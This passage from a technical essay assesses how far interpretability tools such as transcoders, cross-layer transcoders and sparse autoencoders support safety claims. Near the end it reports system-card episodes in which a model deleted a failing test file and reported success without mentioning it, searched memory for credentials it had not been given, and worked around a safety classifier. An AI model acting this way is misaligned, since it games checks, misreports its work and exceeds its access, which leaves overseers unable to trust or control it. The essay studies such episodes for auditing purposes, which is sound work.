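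*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests faithfulness more directly by comparing the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices with the same pattern of entries and 0 for unrelated ones. The two matrices in Olah's example would score 0.58. In Gemma 3 4B, the score was only about 0.3.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP can respond to thousands. Olah also expects superposition to add many small responses to a real network's Jacobian that researchers have no reason to reproduce. It is more worrying that features that nearly copy a single neuron account for almost all of the 0.3, and the remaining features score about 0.05 on their own. So the features that add something beyond the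 network's own neurons have the least support as descriptions of its mechanism. In a preliminary look at two open CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers resembled neurons least.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians in the 18-layer research model and found that transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they grew. Larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error, so faithfulness could get worse as reconstruction improves.

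### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, used for much open-source software, lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got opposite explanations.

With per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features produce the word "sell". One promotes words about selling and responds partly to signs that the text is a software licence. The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. On this account, the model mostly applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction. In the cross-layer transcoder's graph, the features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on everything. This graph has no equivalent of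 the verb-list features, and the model appears to be reciting from memory.

Lange and colleagues then found the verb-list features active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Turning the features down changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. These results favour the per-layer account. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues warn that Gemma may look the phrase up, in which case the intermediate structure is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. One reader suggested that the CLT might just have missed a feature in this one case.

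The licence is also one of the most repeated texts on the internet, and repetition led Olah's transcoder to memorise a point that the network treated like any other. Whichever account is right, a developer who wanted to know whether a model works out its answers or recalls them would reach a different conclusion depending on which transcoder they used.

### How far the mechanisms can diverge

Olah thinks matching activations narrows the possible mechanisms. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if they must also have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder has to predict the network's true state after a single nonlinear step, which limits how different its method can be.

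The argument that matching activations means matching mechanisms is stronger for per-layer transcoders than for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In the Boolean network, the CLT had the right values after each layer, but its values after the second layer no longer depended on those after the first.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides some experimental support for Olah's view. It describes a network whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so researchers can check whether an approximating model finds them. A transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and the vectors it found were also closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity 53% higher. The test favoured the transcoder, though, because transcoders assume the kind of sparse computation that the network was built to have.

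Some readers of Lange and colleagues argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied with the example of two multiplication programs, one that adds $x$ to itself $y$ times and one that uses the method taught in school. Anyone who mistook one for the other would predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about how the program works.

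The readers' standard seems sufficient for most safety claims, since a developer mainly needs to know what the network will do. But nobody can test every input a deployed network will meet, and the reason to trust a mechanistic finding on untested inputs is that it describes the real mechanism. A rater who accepts the readers' weaker standard therefore still has to ask how likely the finding is to do so.

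### Proposed remedies

Olah's remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a second penalty to the transcoder's training:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's. At the repeated point in the toy example it is 6, even though the reconstruction error there is 0. Computing whole Jacobians would be far too slow in a large network, but comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small random changes gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, using this penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder can also lower the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active.

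He tried the penalty only on the toy model. In language models, researchers have mostly used Jacobians to measure faithfulness. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, replaced transcoder features with linear transformations that switch on and off. These matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than a transcoder with the same number of active units, but each transformation is harder to interpret.

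Lange and colleagues think the most promising change to CLTs is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately. A feature that writes to four layers would then receive a penalty of 4 instead of 2, the same as four separate features. One researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported informally that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers and made training harder to tune.

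Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer network would need about 400 decoders instead of 3,240, so CLTs would also take much less compute to train. Shortcuts within five layers would still be possible. Lange and colleagues had not tested either idea when they proposed it.

*Cross-Layer TopK* includes a relevant comparison, though it was designed for another purpose. The Qwen3-8B CLT left 27.64% of the variance unexplained when every layer had to use exactly 10 features, and 27.07% when it could distribute them freely across layers. Preventing features from concentrating in particular layers therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. It may not restore missing steps, however, because early features could still write to later layers.

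*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* initialized each transcoder feature to the input direction of one of the network's own neurons. After training, 92% of features still had an input direction similar to some neuron's, compared with 11% after an ordinary random start, and the reconstruction loss was about the same. Two transcoders can therefore fit the activations about equally well with largely different features.

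### Rival explanations, random seeds and random networks

Multiple explanations can fit a network even when researchers study its own neurons. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also looked for places in the network where each of two candidate algorithms could be running, and 159 of these places passed a strict test that required the algorithm and the network to respond identically to interventions.

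Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so fewer explanations may fit a language model, which has to do many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such models. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that having several explanations is harmless if each is good enough for predicting and controlling the network.

Features also change with the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the seed. Only 30% of the features recurred. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

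Later work is partly reassuring. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that do recur. Different SAEs may therefore describe the same space with different axes, which would be a serious problem for claims about a single feature but only a minor one for claims about the space.

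Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments show that reconstruction reveals little about individual features. They compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on a tenth as much data reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 29% of its features closely matched features in the larger run. With a hundredth of the data, 2% did. In one loosely matched pair, one feature was about cancer and medical research and the other was about mathematical expressions and code.

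Transcoders have the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that widening a transcoder from 32,000 to a million features raised the number that recurred across seeds only from about 9,800 to 22,000. At least about half of the recurring features were near-copies of neurons.

Features that look meaningful may not reflect anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for trained networks with SAEs for networks whose weights were random. If the usual automatic interpretability scores can't separate the two, a high score is poor evidence of a learned mechanism. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs explained nearly as much variance as normal ones, which suggests that a high reconstruction score is poor evidence too. These results cast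 more doubt on the scores than on the features, since an SAE may still find real structure in a trained network.

### What this implies for a rating

A finding about how a network reaches an answer should be rated down one level if it rests on a graph alone, no matter how low the error is. A finding that the activations contain some information may not need to be rated down, because it depends less on the steps the network takes.

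Several checks could reduce this deduction even if reconstruction does not improve. A rater could ask whether per-layer and cross-layer transcoders give the same account, whether that account holds after retraining with another seed, and whether the Jacobians agree on the relevant inputs. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite GRADE as a precedent for the auditing guidelines they want. They propose another check, which is to run each method on baselines such as random models and confirm that it does worse there.

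Méloux and colleagues found non-uniqueness in a network's own neurons, so it lowers confidence in any claim to have found the one true algorithm, whether or not the study used a replacement model. Counting it as indirectness would penalise transcoder findings for a weakness that direct studies share.

CLTs also have a known bias towards merging several steps into one, and repeated data can make a transcoder show memorisation that isn't there. The bias towards merging steps gives no reason to doubt an intermediate step that does appear in a CLT's graph, such as Texas in the Dallas experiment. But if the graph shows only a shallow lookup, the network may still be computing something in between. A deduction of two levels would be reasonable for a safety case that uses such a graph to show that a network does not reason or plan in several steps, because this is where the CLT is most likely to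 mislead.

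## What interventions in the original network establish

A transcoder that computes its output through different steps than the original network should make wrong predictions about the effects of perturbing one of those steps in the network. Perturbation tests of attribution graphs rely on this. Passing such a test is stronger evidence if a wrong graph would probably have failed it.

### Constrained patching

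A feature exists only in the transcoder, so researchers cannot switch it off directly in the original network. Instead, they change the network's activations by the vector that the feature writes. This is simple for a per-layer transcoder, but with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) they risk counting a feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original network, the MLP in layer 3 may produce some of its output in response to what layer 2 wrote. Subtracting the feature's layer 2 vector may therefore already change layer 3's output, and subtracting its layer 3 vector as well would remove the same effect again.

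Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original network on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the output $y^\ell$ of every MLP.
2. Choose a feature, a range of layers and a multiplier $M$. A multiplier of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, calculate a new MLP output, where $a$ is the feature's activation and $d^\ell$ is the vector it writes to that layer:

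$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (M - 1)\, a\, d^\ell$$

4. Run the network again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values and the attention patterns fixed at the recorded ones.
5. After the last layer in the range, let the network's own MLPs respond as usual. Record the output, and use the CLT's encoder to read off the later features.

Suppose an MLP's output is (3, 4), and a feature with activation 2 writes in the direction (1, 0), so it contributes (2, 0). Removing the feature gives (1, 4), and reversing it gives (−1, 4).

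Because the MLPs inside the range can't respond, the test misses any effect that would have passed through them. An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range, so it includes these effects. But it has to encode and decode features repeatedly, and the errors can cascade.

### How well the graphs predict the effects

In one case study, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. In the graph, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the features for size mostly intact, and the network answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the network answered 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92. They advise treating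 such "numerology" with caution.

They also tested the graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts, by removing every feature in the graph one at a time and recording how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up all the paths from one feature to another. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, was 0.72, so the links that the graphs rank as strong mostly are strong. But the comparison used absolute values, so a graph that showed inhibition as excitation would have scored just as well.

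A third test compared the local replacement model with the original network as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in both and measured how the activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other. If two vectors $u$ and $v$ have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, then

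$$\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|u\|^2} = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

A cosine of 0.8 means the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. The discrepancies compound over later layers and are worse for the size of the change than for its direction. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their successful case studies. A likely reason is that the case studies are easier tests. They usually perturb a whole group of features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. The graphs make much finer predictions, such as how a single feature at any layer affects any other feature, and these predictions are much less accurate many layers downstream.

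Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, provide a separate check by tracing graphs through the image model FLUX.1[schnell], which has one stream of activations for the image and another for the text prompt. They took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29. The rest of the model ran normally, including attention. The average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for graphs that explained an image feature and 0.55 for graphs that explained a text feature. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. In two other image models, the median correlations were 0.64 and 0.57.

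The ordinary (Pearson) correlations were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74, but they depend mostly on a few strong links, which the graphs predicted well. Among weaker links, two pairs of features with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect. The 86 graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they are not a random sample. A rater could take these results as good evidence that graphs identify the main influences, but the results don't justify confidence in any particular weak link.

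### Agreement that is guaranteed

Some apparent confirmations would occur however bad the transcoder was. For example, the local replacement model would still match the original network's output exactly. Perturbing features inside the local replacement model is no better as a test. Mazur and colleagues point out that the result must agree with the graph because the graph came from that model, so they removed features in the original network instead.

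Testing a direct link between two features in the original network also provides little evidence that the network uses those features. Ameisen and colleagues concede that when attention stays frozen, these links are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Suppose feature A has activation 2 and writes (1, 0), and feature B reads the direction (0.5, 0.5). A then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to B's input, so removing A lowers that input by 1. No MLP output changes in between, so the result depends only on A's activation and the two vectors. It would be the same even if both features were artifacts of the transcoder.

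If the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting some word, then removing A lowers B automatically. But C and the word will change as predicted only if the network's own MLPs respond to the change as the graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard these knock-on effects as the nontrivial part of a perturbation experiment. Their correlation of 0.72 covers both direct and indirect links, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict knock-on effects.

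In their experiment on "an accountant", Hanna and Ameisen removed the planning features or multiplied them by five. They then repeated these interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features reduced the probability of the correct article as often as it increased it. So the planning features worked partly through later features, including those that promote "a" or "an", as the graph showed. They also intervened on randomly chosen features. Removing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help. These two controls make the result considerably stronger evidence than a successful intervention alone.

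### Steering strength and the choice of layer

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to multiply features by negative numbers instead, and when they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets. In the acronym example, reversing the group of features that promote a second letter "A" had only a minor effect on "DAG", but multiplying them by −5 had a clear effect. They suspect that larger interventions are needed because their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely. Mazur and colleagues used multipliers as low as −80 in some experiments.

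A GRADE reviewer would be wary of a drug trial that used many times the normal dose, because even a real effect at that dose might be weak evidence about ordinary use.

Selection is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is defensible, because a range that ends too late overwrites the features that should pass the effect on. But trying more layers and strengths raises the chance of finding a combination that works, whether or not the graph is right.

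Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows how much can depend on these choices. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the rhyming line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers took this as evidence of planning, but did not document the strength of the intervention.

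Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available CLTs. He tested seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, each at eight strengths and at every position in the prompt. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In two combinations the new rhyming word reached a probability of 0.48 and 0.85, enough to change the text. In four others it stayed below 0.00001. In one combination, replacing a single added feature changed the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

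The effective position also differed, since it was the last token before the rhyming word in six combinations, one token earlier in the seventh, and never the line break. Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, presumably because an intervention there acts almost directly on the next word. The location therefore gives no evidence of planning in these models. The size of the effect is more informative, because in the two successful combinations no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.003.

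When Jacopin intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the added word nearly always became the first word of the line, and the rhyme didn't change. He then replaced the network's entire state at the line break, without using the CLT, with its state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Poor features therefore can't explain the negative result at that position.

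Jacopin does not claim to have refuted the original finding. His models are far smaller than Haiku, and he chose features by the words they promote instead of tracing them through a graph, a method that favours features that act just before a word appears. But the experiment shows that seeing the matching word after adding a feature is weak evidence of a plan, and that a result from one network may not hold in another.

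### When a larger effect is not better evidence

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that an intervention that changes the output more has not necessarily isolated the mechanism better. The paper examines distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that replacing the network's activation along it with the activation from a second input produces the second input's answer. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the entire state, which seems odd because the direction is only part of that state.

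The explanation is that the rest of the state pushes the other way. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest} = \text{effect of the whole}$$

If copying the whole state moves the answer by 1 unit and copying one direction moves it by 3, copying the rest must move it by −2. Training that rewards larger effects will find directions like this even if they don't represent the concept more cleanly. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess effect disappeared.

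Transcoder training does not reward large effects, so features should be less prone to this. But a researcher who picks the layer and strength with the largest effect reintroduces some of the pressure toward large effects. Copying the whole state is a useful reference because it involves no training and no choice of direction.

A second comparison tests features chosen from the graph against features chosen by a simpler method. Mazur and colleagues wanted to stop their image model from painting objects their usual red when the prompt asked for another colour. They suppressed a feature for red and three others from its attribution graph, and 82.1% of images had the requested colour. When they instead chose the three additional features because they tended to be active at the same time as the red feature, 76.7% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's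 features ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%. The evidence for using the graph is therefore that it led to less damage to the object, since the simpler method changed the colour about as often.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can even have exactly the predicted effect through a part of the network that plays no role in normal use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a toy network of three hidden neurons. In a simple version, an input $x$ sets the neurons to $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

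$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third neuron affects the output. The first follows the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero.

An input of 1 gives the neurons (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 3 gives the neurons (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. If a researcher copies from the second case into the first, but only along the direction that adds the first two neurons equally, the average of those two neurons must rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Each goes up by 1, and the result is (2, 1, 1). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, or 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. The patch produces this output by activating the second neuron, which no ordinary input activates, so the match doesn't show that this direction normally carries the input to the output, though a researcher could easily conclude that it does.

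Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that isn't connected to the output and repeating the patch. In the toy network, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero for both inputs, so the patch does nothing, which exposes the illusion. They also suggest measuring how much the connected part varies across normal inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute whether one real case in a language model was such an illusion.

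A transcoder feature is less likely to produce this illusion than a direction trained to have a particular effect, because the feature has to help reconstruct the MLP's actual outputs. However, multiplying the feature's activation by −5 or −80 may push the network into states that never occur in normal use, where parts that are normally inactive could respond. The safest tests therefore use values that the feature takes on real prompts.

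### Self-repair

A feature may matter even if removing it changes little, because other parts of the network can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer's output was removed, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found imperfect, noisy self-repair for individual attention heads in several models.

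Self-repair sounds like a backup system that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in these core neurons gradually. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict followed a straight line:

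$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, with 52 of these slopes negative. They call the units with negative slopes counterweights because these units respond against the core's signal, even when nobody has intervened.

Suppose the core adds 10 to the verdict normally and nothing at $\lambda = 0$, and a counterweight has an own value of 1 and a slope of −3, so it contributes −2 normally and 1 at $\lambda = 0$. If the contributions add, the total is 10 − 2 = 8 normally and 0 + 1 = 1 at $\lambda = 0$, so removing the core's signal lowers the total by 7, not 10. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, but because it goes from opposing the verdict to supporting it, an observer might think it had switched on as a backup.

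The response levels off once the intervention goes beyond the opposite statement's value, so researchers can't estimate the effect in normal use by scaling down the effect of a very strong intervention. Zero isn't a neutral setting either, because it falls at a different point on the scale for each prompt.

Compensation mostly hides effects, so it rarely gives a reason to doubt a test that found one. But it seriously weakens a claim that a feature plays no role. If a developer removes a feature linked to deception and the network behaves as before, the feature may be irrelevant, or other parts of the network may have made up for the loss.

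### Which parts of a finding become direct evidence

Šekrst and Geld object that the features manipulated in the Dallas experiment belong to the transcoder. This objection affects some parts of a finding more than others. The effect of shifting the original network's activations along a direction is a fact about that network, even if the replacement model used to find the direction is poor.

| Part of the claim | Evidence after a successful test |
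|---|---|
| Changing this direction changes this behaviour on this prompt | Direct |
| The effect passes through a certain later feature | Direct for the change in activations, if it was a knock-on effect; otherwise indirect |
| The direction does this at its normal strength | Direct only if the test used normal values |
| The feature means what its label says | Indirect |
| The graph shows the full pathway | Indirect |
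| The same mechanism operates on other prompts | Indirect |

A rater need not rate down the first of these for relying on a transcoder. The label is harder to confirm, because several labels usually predict the same result. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented numbers ending in 6 and 9. On 36 + 59, both labels predict that suppressing the feature will disturb the last digit, so that test could not have exposed the mistake. They would need a prompt for which the labels predict different results, such as 32 + 53, where the sum ends in 5 but the numbers end in 2 and 3.

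Evidence for the full pathway remains indirect because each test covers only a few links. Another route could run alongside them through error nodes, or through changes in attention, which constrained patching doesn't allow. A rater could accept the tested links and still rate the evidence down one level for the claim that they make up the whole mechanism.

Even direct evidence about how a network handles one kind of prompt can be nearly useless for another, so claims about other prompts need tests on those prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes two circuits in GPT-2, one for completing sequences and one for working out which person a sentence refers to. The researchers found them by removing each of the network's 32,491 connections directly, without an approximating model. On a scale where 1 means a circuit fully reproduces the network's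 performance, the sequence circuit scored −0.15 on the person task, and the person circuit scored 0.14 on sequences.

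## How the discount varies with the claim and the inputs

The same replacement model can provide fair evidence for one claim and almost none for another, even when both claims are about the same episode. One example is from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

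Anthropic examined the episode with an SAE. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active as the model deleted the file, but no feature suggested that the model was considering how someone would grade its work. A second tool, a language model trained to summarise activations in words, produced phrases about graders on about 10% of tokens. Its summaries can include false details, but Anthropic trusted them here because the phrases recurred so often. Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for graders, so it accepted the SAE's evidence of rule-breaking but did not treat the lack of a grader feature as evidence that the model wasn't considering grading.

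### Why absence is harder to show

Some invented numbers show why this was reasonable. Suppose a rater initially thinks it 50% likely that a network is using some concept. There is a 30% chance that the SAE has learned a feature for the concept, and such a feature fires 90% of the time when the network uses it. A feature with that label fires by mistake 2% of the time. The chance of seeing the feature fire is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 if the network is using the concept, and 0.02 if it isn't. After looking at the features, the rater should believe that the network is using the concept with probability

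$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.02} \approx 93\% \ \text{(feature fires)}, \qquad \frac{0.73}{0.73 + 0.98} \approx 43\% \ \text{(feature silent)}$$

If the feature fires, the rater can be nearly certain of the answer. Silence hardly changes the rater's estimate unless the SAE is very likely to have learned the feature. If that chance were 95%, silence would reduce the probability to 13%. But nobody knows the chance for a real language model, and it is probably low for rare concepts. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, most of the SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features.

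If an SAE never learned a concept, its list of active features doesn't show that anything is missing, so a reader can't tell a missing feature from a missing mechanism. An inactive feature can mislead even when the SAE has learned the concept. Ameisen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's job. The general feature may then respond to American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone who looked only at that feature on a prompt about New York would wrongly conclude that the network wasn't representing an American city.

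A rater can check that the SAE responds when the mechanism is known to be at work. Another episode in the Mythos Preview system card comes close to such a check. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign of an accident. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, so the SAE had learned some relevant features and they could fire in this setting. Their absence during the search is therefore more informative than the absence of features was in the case about graders, but it isn't conclusive, because deliberately planning such a search might have involved a feature that the SAE lacks.

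Interventions can also miss a mechanism. In their study of AI memory, Mao and colleagues looked for the features that Qwen-3 0.6B uses to extract facts about a user. Removing the ten most important features had almost the same effect on the next token's probability as removing random ones, with a difference of 0.004. Yet the model recalled 54% of the facts in a test of the whole memory system, so it must extract them somehow. Mao and colleagues use "no detectable signal" to mean only that they detected no contribution within the MLP pathway they traced. When they used prompts from a different memory system, the extraction features had a sizeable effect even in this model.

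A rater should take at least two levels off a claim that a mechanism is absent if the only evidence is that the relevant features did not fire. The rater could take off one level instead if the same features fired in comparable cases where the mechanism was known to operate.

### What an active feature establishes

Laboratories mostly use SAEs to look for things that are present. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) describes how researchers at Anthropic usually find transcripts of concerning behaviour and then look for important features active in them. The transcript is direct evidence of what the model did, so the features only have to help explain that behaviour.

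An active feature supports a narrower claim than its label may suggest, because a network may represent something without using it. Barez and colleagues point out that research from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in networks' activations, and that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding it there.

A feature may also affect behavior in an unexpected direction. An early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model stopped looking for credentials and went about the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also stopped the search, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suspects that such features represent both the risky action and disapproval of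 it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect when the feature is strong.

The feature is therefore fair evidence that the model represented the risk, and a rater might take off one level for the uncertain label. It would be poor evidence that the model intended harm. Anthropic drew a similar distinction when the model worked around a safety classifier. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but Anthropic concluded only that the model represented the fact that it was circumventing a check, not that it considered this wrong.

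### Attention and inactive features

Attribution graphs also have gaps that a larger transcoder would not fill. The simplest example from Ameisen and colleagues is the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a language model continues with "Sally". Researchers had already worked out how small attention-only models do this. An attention head called an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier "Aunt" and copies it. But the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku only shows arrows from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

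Direct experiments can fill in some of what a graph leaves out. The graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II didn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct, so Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand. They found three features that seem to fire on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers still don't know how attention uses them. The model might instead attach a shared marker to "B" and "1945" and use the marker to find the letter.

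Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and they chose case studies where it mattered less. The good results of their perturbation tests therefore come from favourable prompts. A rater shouldn't assume similar accuracy where a network's behaviour probably depends mostly on attention, as it may when the network has to choose between conflicting instructions in a long prompt.

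The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter just as much. For example, to explain why Haiku makes up an answer, researchers need to know what kept its "can't answer" features inactive. But these are among tens of millions of inactive features, far too many to add to a graph.

Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and studying features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. A developer investigating a successful jailbreak could likewise compare it with a version of the request that the network refused. Without such a comparison, the graph would leave out the refusal features that should have been active and whatever suppressed them.

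### From tested prompts to untested ones

Safety cases usually need a mechanism to operate on untested prompts. A graph describes one prompt, and its features may not reappear on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, even though individual features looked as if they meant "say 'during'". A developer who successfully tested one of these features on one prompt might find it inactive on another prompt with the same answer.

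Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary captures more of the network's computation, so it is more useful for claims about a single prompt. But it splits a general mechanism into narrower features, which makes it harder to show that the same mechanism operates across prompts. Grouping similar features by hand helps, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is laborious and probably loses information.

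In principle, the transcoder's weights could help show whether a mechanism is general, because the connections between features don't depend on the prompt. In arithmetic, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from one feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and from another for adding numbers ending in 7 and 8. In Haiku, features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. These are encouraging signs of generality, but Ameisen and colleagues found most such connections difficult to understand, partly because they leave out attention.

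The alternative is to test more prompts. Suppose a developer draws 20 prompts at random from real use and the mechanism operates on all 20. The upper 95% confidence limit on how often it fails is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

With 300 successful prompts and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1%. But that limit only applies to prompts like those in the sample. If the tests use short questions and the deployed network carries out long tasks, testing another 300 short questions won't establish a limit for the long tasks.

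Unusual prompts are a particular concern because approximating models reconstruct them less well, as with the garbled request for malicious software. Even a CLT with no error on its training data could make large errors on other data, and Ameisen and colleagues can only hope that varied training data reduces this risk. When a claim covers attacks or rare emergencies, a rater should lower the rating by one level for the change in inputs, unless someone has tested such inputs in the deployed network. GRADE makes the same adjustment when the population changes.

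### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Approximating models are expensive to train, so researchers often reuse one trained on a related network. That network is often the base model, which has learned to predict general text but hasn't had the further training that makes it an assistant. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents from its original training data, and applied it to conversations with later versions.

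SAEs trained on a base model seem to transfer well to its chat version by the usual measures. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, base-model SAEs worsened the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, for Gemma 2 2B, inserting a base-model SAE's reconstruction added 0.863 to the loss of the base model and 0.886 to that of the chat version.

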